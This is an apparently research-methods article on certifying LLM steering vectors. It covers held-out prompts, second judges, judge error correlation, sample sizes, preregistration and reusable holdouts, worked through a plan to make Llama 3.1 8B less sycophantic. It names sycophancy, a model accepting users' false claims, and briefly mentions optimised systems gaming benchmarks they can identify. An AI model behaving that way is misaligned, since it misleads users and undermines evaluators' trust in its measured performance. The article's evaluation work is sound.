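The correction treats human scores as the truth, so the choice of raters and questions matters. Researchers who rate their own model's replies hope for a particular result. Hiding the condition from raters helps, but strong steering is often obvious from the text, as when a reply degenerates into emojis. Luo and colleagues protect better against this bias by mixing replies steered with the real vector, its opposite and control directions. A rater who can tell that a reply was steered still doesn't know which direction produced it.

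Showing raters the judge's label before they decide weakens the check further. People tend to accept a plausible label on a borderline reply, so the study partly measures their willingness to disagree with the judge. Showing the label would raise agreement most on borderline replies, where an independent opinion is most useful.

A shared rubric can also make people repeat the judge's errors. For the concept score, AxBench instructs the judge to ignore grammar and coherence. A person following the same instructions should also give credit to a garbled reply that mentions the concept. Agreement then shows that the judge applies the rubric correctly, but not whether the rubric measures what users want.

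Jeong and colleagues gave raters the judge's three scales and an example, a four-word request about headphones that earned full marks on each. To test whether the scales also identify real users, they compared the user's last message in 998 real conversations with GPT-5's attempt to reconstruct it. The judge gave the real messages an average of 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94, and it preferred the reconstruction in only 12% of pairs. This is evidence that the scales describe how users write, which agreement between the raters and the judge could not have provided.

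Cost is less of an obstacle than researchers often suggest, at least for a sample. The 30 participants received £5.40 each, or £162 in total before any platform fees. Collecting one rating for each of 1,200 messages would have measured the average effect more precisely than collecting six for each of 200, and generating the extra messages would have cost very little. Researchers still need several ratings of some messages to find out how much people disagree, especially for traits like informality.

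Even accurate ratings can favour too much steering, because people may give a trait higher scores even when it has not become more realistic. Jeong and colleagues also used the role vector to simulate students in mathematics tutoring, and compared the simulated messages with those of real students. GPT-5 Mini labelled both sets, but the target was the real students' behaviour.

| Share of messages with | Real students | Unsteered | Strength 0.3 |
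|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering brought misunderstandings close to the rate among real students but barely changed the excess of questions. It also made doubt and mistakes far too common. A panel rating how unsure each message sounded would probably have scored the strongest setting highest, although the unsteered model was closer to real students on that measure.

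## How to design a study that keeps tuning and certification apart

A single study can combine new prompts, a second judge, a transfer test and human ratings with moderate resources. Suppose a team wants to make Llama 3.1 8B less sycophantic, so that it accepts fewer false claims from users. Pres and colleagues advise researchers to state which properties steered replies must have to count as a success. Here, the model should correct users more often when they are wrong and still agree when they are right.

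### A plan for a sycophancy vector

The team collects 784 factual questions and divides them once, into 300 for building the vector, 100 for tuning and 384 for certifying. Each tuning or certifying question has two versions, one where the user asserts a wrong answer and one where the user asserts the right one. Both versions and any rewordings stay in the same set so that the certifying prompts don't repeat facts from tuning.

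1. The model answers the 300 building questions twice, once with an instruction to please the user and once with an instruction to be candid. The tuning judge removes replies that ignore the instruction, and the team averages the remaining differences in activations.
2. The team steers away from sycophancy at four layers and five strengths, which makes 20 settings. A script rules out settings with more than 5% looping or unfinished replies. Among the rest, the team picks the one at which the tuning judge finds the fewest accepted falsehoods, provided that agreement with correct users falls by no more than 3 points.
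3. The team freezes the intervention in writing.
4. A judge from another model family, with its own rubric, scores replies to the 768 certifying prompts. The replies come from the unsteered model, the steered model and an unsteered model with an instruction not to flatter. The tuning judge scores the same replies.
5. For the transfer test, users ask for feedback on a short draft they are proud of. The team plants a factual error in 200 drafts and adds a correct version of each. The certifying judge checks whether the model points out the planted error, and whether it invents errors in the correct drafts.
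6. People rate a random sample of steered and unsteered replies without knowing which is which.
7. The team publishes the result and does not return to tuning.

The written freeze should cover the vector, layer, strength, token positions, sampling settings, maximum reply length, both rubrics and the exact versions of the judges. Luo and colleagues also stored a hash of each steering direction before opening the test outputs. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

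Exclusion rules should be frozen too. The simplest rule is to count a looping or unfinished reply as a failure. Dropping such replies would favour strong steering, which is more likely to cause them.

If the vector fails, the team reports the failure, as Raj did. The team can try again with new certifying prompts, but should then report the number of attempts in the paper. With an ordinary 95% interval, a useless vector has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on each attempt, and about a 12% chance of appearing to help at least once in five attempts.

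### Sample sizes and cost

Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, so the team can analyse the difference on each prompt. The number of prompts it needs is

n = (1.96s/w)²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and w is the margin of error at 95% confidence. With s = 0.5 and w = 0.05, n is about 384. A standard deviation of 0.5 would arise if steering improved 24.5% of the yes-or-no verdicts and worsened 4.5%, a net gain of 20 points. If the rate of accepted falsehoods fell from 50% to 30%, a study that used different prompts for the two versions would need about 700 for each.

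With 384 prompts, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 7 points. A margin of 0.10 requires 96 prompts, and a margin of 0.025 requires more than 1,500.

Fewer verdicts should change when the user is right. If steering changes 9% of them, equally in both directions, the standard deviation of the change per verdict is 0.3. The one-sided 95% bound is then 2.5 points below the estimate, so the study can usually rule out a loss of 5 points when there is no real loss.

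| Stage | Judge calls | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering 600 replies for the vector | 600 | 0 |
| Tuning: 41 versions on 200 prompts | 8,200 | 0 |
| Checking the judges on 200 labelled replies | 200 | 200 |
| Certifying: 3 versions on 768 prompts, two judges | 4,608 | 0 |
| Transfer: 3 versions on 400 drafts | 1,200 | 0 |
| Blinded sample: 400 replies, 100 of them rated twice | 0 | 500 |
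| Total | 14,808 | 700 |

The 41 versions are the unsteered model, the 20 steering settings and 20 candidate instructions for the baseline. The certifying judge accounts for only a quarter of the calls. At the rate Jeong and colleagues paid their raters, 700 ratings would cost about £95, though rating longer replies would cost more.

The blinded sample contains steered and unsteered replies to 150 prompts in which the user is wrong and 50 in which the user is right. If the certifying judge misjudges 8% of replies in each condition, correcting its estimate with the human ratings gives a margin of error of about 7 points for the main effect. Having humans rate the replies to all 384 prompts in which the user is wrong would reduce the margin to 5 points.

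Both judges could also score three losing settings on the wrong-user prompts, which would take another 2,304 calls. This would give a direct estimate of the error the judges share, which steering research still lacks.

### Choosing two independent judges

A judge from another company can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The errors of frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07.

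That low figure does not make a small judge good for certification. The small judges were wrong on about 34% of pairs, and the frontier judges on 11%. These rates imply that a small judge would repeat roughly 43% of a frontier judge's mistakes, only slightly less than the 48% that another frontier judge would repeat. Most of the small judge's repeats would be coincidences, which distort an average less than systematic shared errors do. But a judge that is wrong this often makes any effect it measures look smaller.

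Hossain and colleagues predicted that judges from the same family would share more errors than judges from different families. The prediction held on one dataset but failed on another. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using judges from different families is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that they will share fewer errors.

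Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared them with the majority of 100 human annotators. The effective number of independent judges is

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges, and at this correlation no panel could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The team would probably learn more from a sample of human ratings than from a third or fourth judge.

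The rubric is another possible source of shared error. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make their errors independent. Changing the prompt format did not change error correlation on one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, but the question in both formats was which answer was better. A rubric with a different question can expose a flaw in the first one. For example, the tuning judge could assess whether the reply defers to the user, while the certifying judge identifies which answer a reader would take from it. Someone who did not write the contrasting instructions should write the second rubric.

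The tuning and certifying measures may not be separate if their classifiers share training data, or if one model both writes the source texts and scores the steered replies. The certifying judge should also come from a different model family than the steered model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family.

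The team therefore measures shared errors directly. People label 200 replies from the tuning runs, half of them steered, and the team compares both judges with these labels. If each judge is wrong on 10% of replies and their errors are independent, they should share about two mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, they should share about ten. The team can replace a judge at this stage, but must not use the certifying judge's scores to choose a setting.

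Two judges with different rubrics may measure different things, so a lower certifying score does not prove the tuning score wrong. Human labels can help distinguish these cases. If people answer the tuning judge's own question and their labels support the certifying score, the tuning score was wrong. If they find that a reply corrects a factual error but still sounds deferential, both scores may be correct, and the paper should report two effects.

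Reserving the best judge for certification means tuning with a weaker one, which will probably find a worse setting. The earlier three-part formula gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose there are 20 settings and 100 prompts, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the judge errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 for the weaker judge and 0.05 for the better one. The weaker judge then finds a setting that is really 0.12 better than average, and the better judge finds one that is 0.15 better, so reserving the better judge loses about 3 points of real effect. But if the better judge tuned the vector and then certified its own choice, it would overstate the lead by about 4 points. A team that cares most about the quality of the final product could reasonably tune with the best judge and have people certify the result.

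### Narrowing the search and tuning the baseline

The team could also choose the strength without any behaviour scores, as Luo and colleagues did by limiting how much steering disturbs neutral text. The judge would then compare only four layers, which would reduce the expected maximum m from 1.87 to 1.03 and the tuning calls for steering from 4,000 to 800. However, a strength that keeps the disturbance to neutral text acceptable may not be the best one for reducing sycophancy. The team would still need a second judge, since the first may overrate steered replies at every strength.

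The team should tune the baseline instruction as much as the vector. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, compare systems at equal token budgets and fix the comparisons in advance. Equal token budgets are fairer than equal numbers of settings when one method uses longer prompts or replies. Even with the same number of candidates, prompting has a more powerful search if a language model rewrites the instruction after each round of scores while the steering grid stays fixed. To avoid this, the team in this plan writes all 20 instructions before scoring any of them.

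### When prompts are scarce

When a behaviour has too few good test cases for three separate sets, a team can use nested cross-validation, rotating through groups of prompts much as Jørgensen and Hansen did with their instructions. With 100 prompts split into five groups of 20, the team uses the tuning judge to choose a setting on 80 prompts and the certifying judge to score it on the other 20. It repeats this for each group and averages the five results. Using a different judge in each role addresses shared judge error, which ordinary nested cross-validation does not.

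Varma and Simon (2006) showed how misleading unnested cross-validation can be in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and no real difference between the two classes, so no classifier could beat a 50% error rate. When they tuned classifiers by cross-validation, the lowest error rate found was below 30% in 38% of datasets for one type of classifier and in 18.5% for another. Nested cross-validation removed nearly all the bias, provided that they repeated every tuning step inside each outer loop.

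For steering, the amount of extra work depends on where the vector comes from. If the team builds the vector from other texts, it needs only one reply to each of the 100 prompts at each of the 20 settings, or 2,000 replies, and can reuse the stored scores in every split. If the vector comes from the same 100 prompts, the team must rebuild it for each split. By the formula in *RobustModelMaker* (2026), five outer groups, four inner groups and 20 settings require 400 fits. Each fit needs scores on 20 prompts, so the team needs 8,000 replies before the final tests.

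As in Jørgensen and Hansen's study, the average describes the tuning procedure, not one setting. Its uncertainty is also hard to estimate. *Cross-validation* (2021) found that ordinary confidence intervals could miss the true value two to three times as often as intended. It proposed a modified procedure, also called nested cross-validation, whose intervals missed at close to the intended rate. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) tested the modified procedure's intervals on small samples and found them variable and too wide.

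If the shortlist is frozen, an alternative from Zhang and colleagues is to split the evaluation questions repeatedly, choosing on one part and scoring on the other. They tuned prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. When they scored the best prompt on the same questions used to choose it, the result was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. That gap includes the best prompt's real advantage, because the reference weights all shortlisted prompts almost equally. Choosing on half the questions and scoring on the other half, averaged over ten splits, lowered the reported accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is a better guide to how much reusing the questions inflates the score.

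### Preregistration

A preregistration is a dated plan that the team cannot edit later. Researchers can write it after tuning, so they are still free to explore while they build the vector. But they need to register the main outcome, the analysis and the conditions for success before anyone sees a certifying score.

Luo and colleagues preregistered their statistical tests, rules for access to the data and conditions for stopping. They kept failed and abandoned runs in the record and disclosed a code correction made after they had opened the test data. An unplanned analysis of the random directions changed how they interpreted one comparison, but they labelled it as unplanned and left the original verdict in place. A preregistered study can include unplanned analyses like this one if readers can tell them from the planned tests.

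Writing the plan early can also reveal that a test is impossible to pass. Luo and colleagues first used 100 random directions in each of three comparisons. The smallest adjusted p-value they could have obtained was about 0.03, but their threshold was 0.01, so they increased the number of directions to 320.

A registered judge can still be inaccurate, so the plan should also specify what to do in that case. Luo and colleagues had set a minimum accuracy for their automatic judge. When it fell short, they treated its results as descriptive only and based the verdict on human ratings.

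### How a shared test wears out

If other teams adopt the 384 certifying questions, the questions gradually become tuning data. Suppose 20 teams test equally good vectors on them. If the sampling errors are independent, the best result will overstate its vector's effect by about 5 points, even if each team tests only once. The problem grows when teams use earlier results to design their next vector.

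Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They split 20,000 examples equally between a training set and a holdout set, and gave each example 10,000 random features and a random label. They kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

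Their solution, the reusable holdout, limits what analysts learn from the holdout set. For each question, an algorithm compares the average scores on the training and holdout data. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero. Analysts can therefore ask a great many questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

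In steering research, the tuning prompts would serve as the training data, but the test sets are too small for the formal guarantee. Under the published constants, the guarantee requires more than five million prompts for 100 questions, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used less strict settings in their experiment, and a holdout set of 10,000 was enough to prevent overfitting.

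They also describe a method that returns only yes or no, which would be more practical for steering. An outside group could keep the prompts sealed, run each vector, answer "pass" or "fail", and retire the set after the first pass. Until then, teams would see only failures, so they couldn't learn which prompts their vectors did well on. If a useless vector has a 0.1% chance of passing, 20 attempts carry at most a 2% chance of a false pass. With 384 prompts, keeping to that 0.1% would mean requiring a measured effect of about 8 points.

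Researchers can learn what a particular judge scores highly even when the prompts are sealed. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) argues that a test stops measuring ability once the system being optimised can identify it, and compares this kind of problem to computerised exams, which limit how often each question appears. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping test sets private, replacing questions regularly and treating any benchmark as temporary. A field could also replace its judges regularly, running the old and new ones together for one round to keep results from different years comparable.

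### A cheaper minimum

Exploratory projects often can't run the full plan, and many don't need it. A reasonable minimum is to freeze the chosen setting and test it on 100 new questions, each with one version in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A second judge scores the steered and unsteered replies, which takes 400 calls, less than 3% of the number in the full plan. A colleague then reads 50 pairs of replies without knowing which reply in each pair is steered.

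The margin of error for the main effect is about 10 points, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 14 points. A good result supports the claim that this setting makes this model accept fewer false claims on questions like these, but not that steering beats prompting or makes the model less sycophantic in other tasks. If the team has only the original judge, a good score on new prompts supports a claim about that judge's score. A score from the tuning prompts alone is a reason to run another test.

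### What to report

A short table can show how each instrument affected the result. This one uses invented results for the sycophancy vector. All scores except the script's are percentage-point reductions in accepted falsehoods or missed errors.

| Instrument | What it touched before the freeze | Steering settings it compared | Tuning score | Certifying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning judge | Source texts, layer, strength, baseline instruction | 20 | 31 | 27 |
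| Script for broken replies | Ruled out settings | 20 | 1% broken | 2% broken |
| Certifying judge | Accuracy check on 200 replies | 0 | – | 21 |
| Blinded raters | Labels for the accuracy check | 0 | – | 20 ± 7, after correction |
| Transfer test, certifying judge | Nothing | 0 | – | 9 |

The fall from 31 to 27 reflects selection noise and any difference between the two sets of questions. The fall from 27 to 21 comes from changing the judge. The human result is closer to the certifying judge's, but its margin of error is too wide to exclude 27. A full report would add the results for correct users, the results for the baseline instruction, and the number of instructions tried.

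The count of settings should include abandoned vectors and rewritten source texts, even if the team scored them only informally. If the team no longer knows how many versions it tried, it should say so and give a lower bound.
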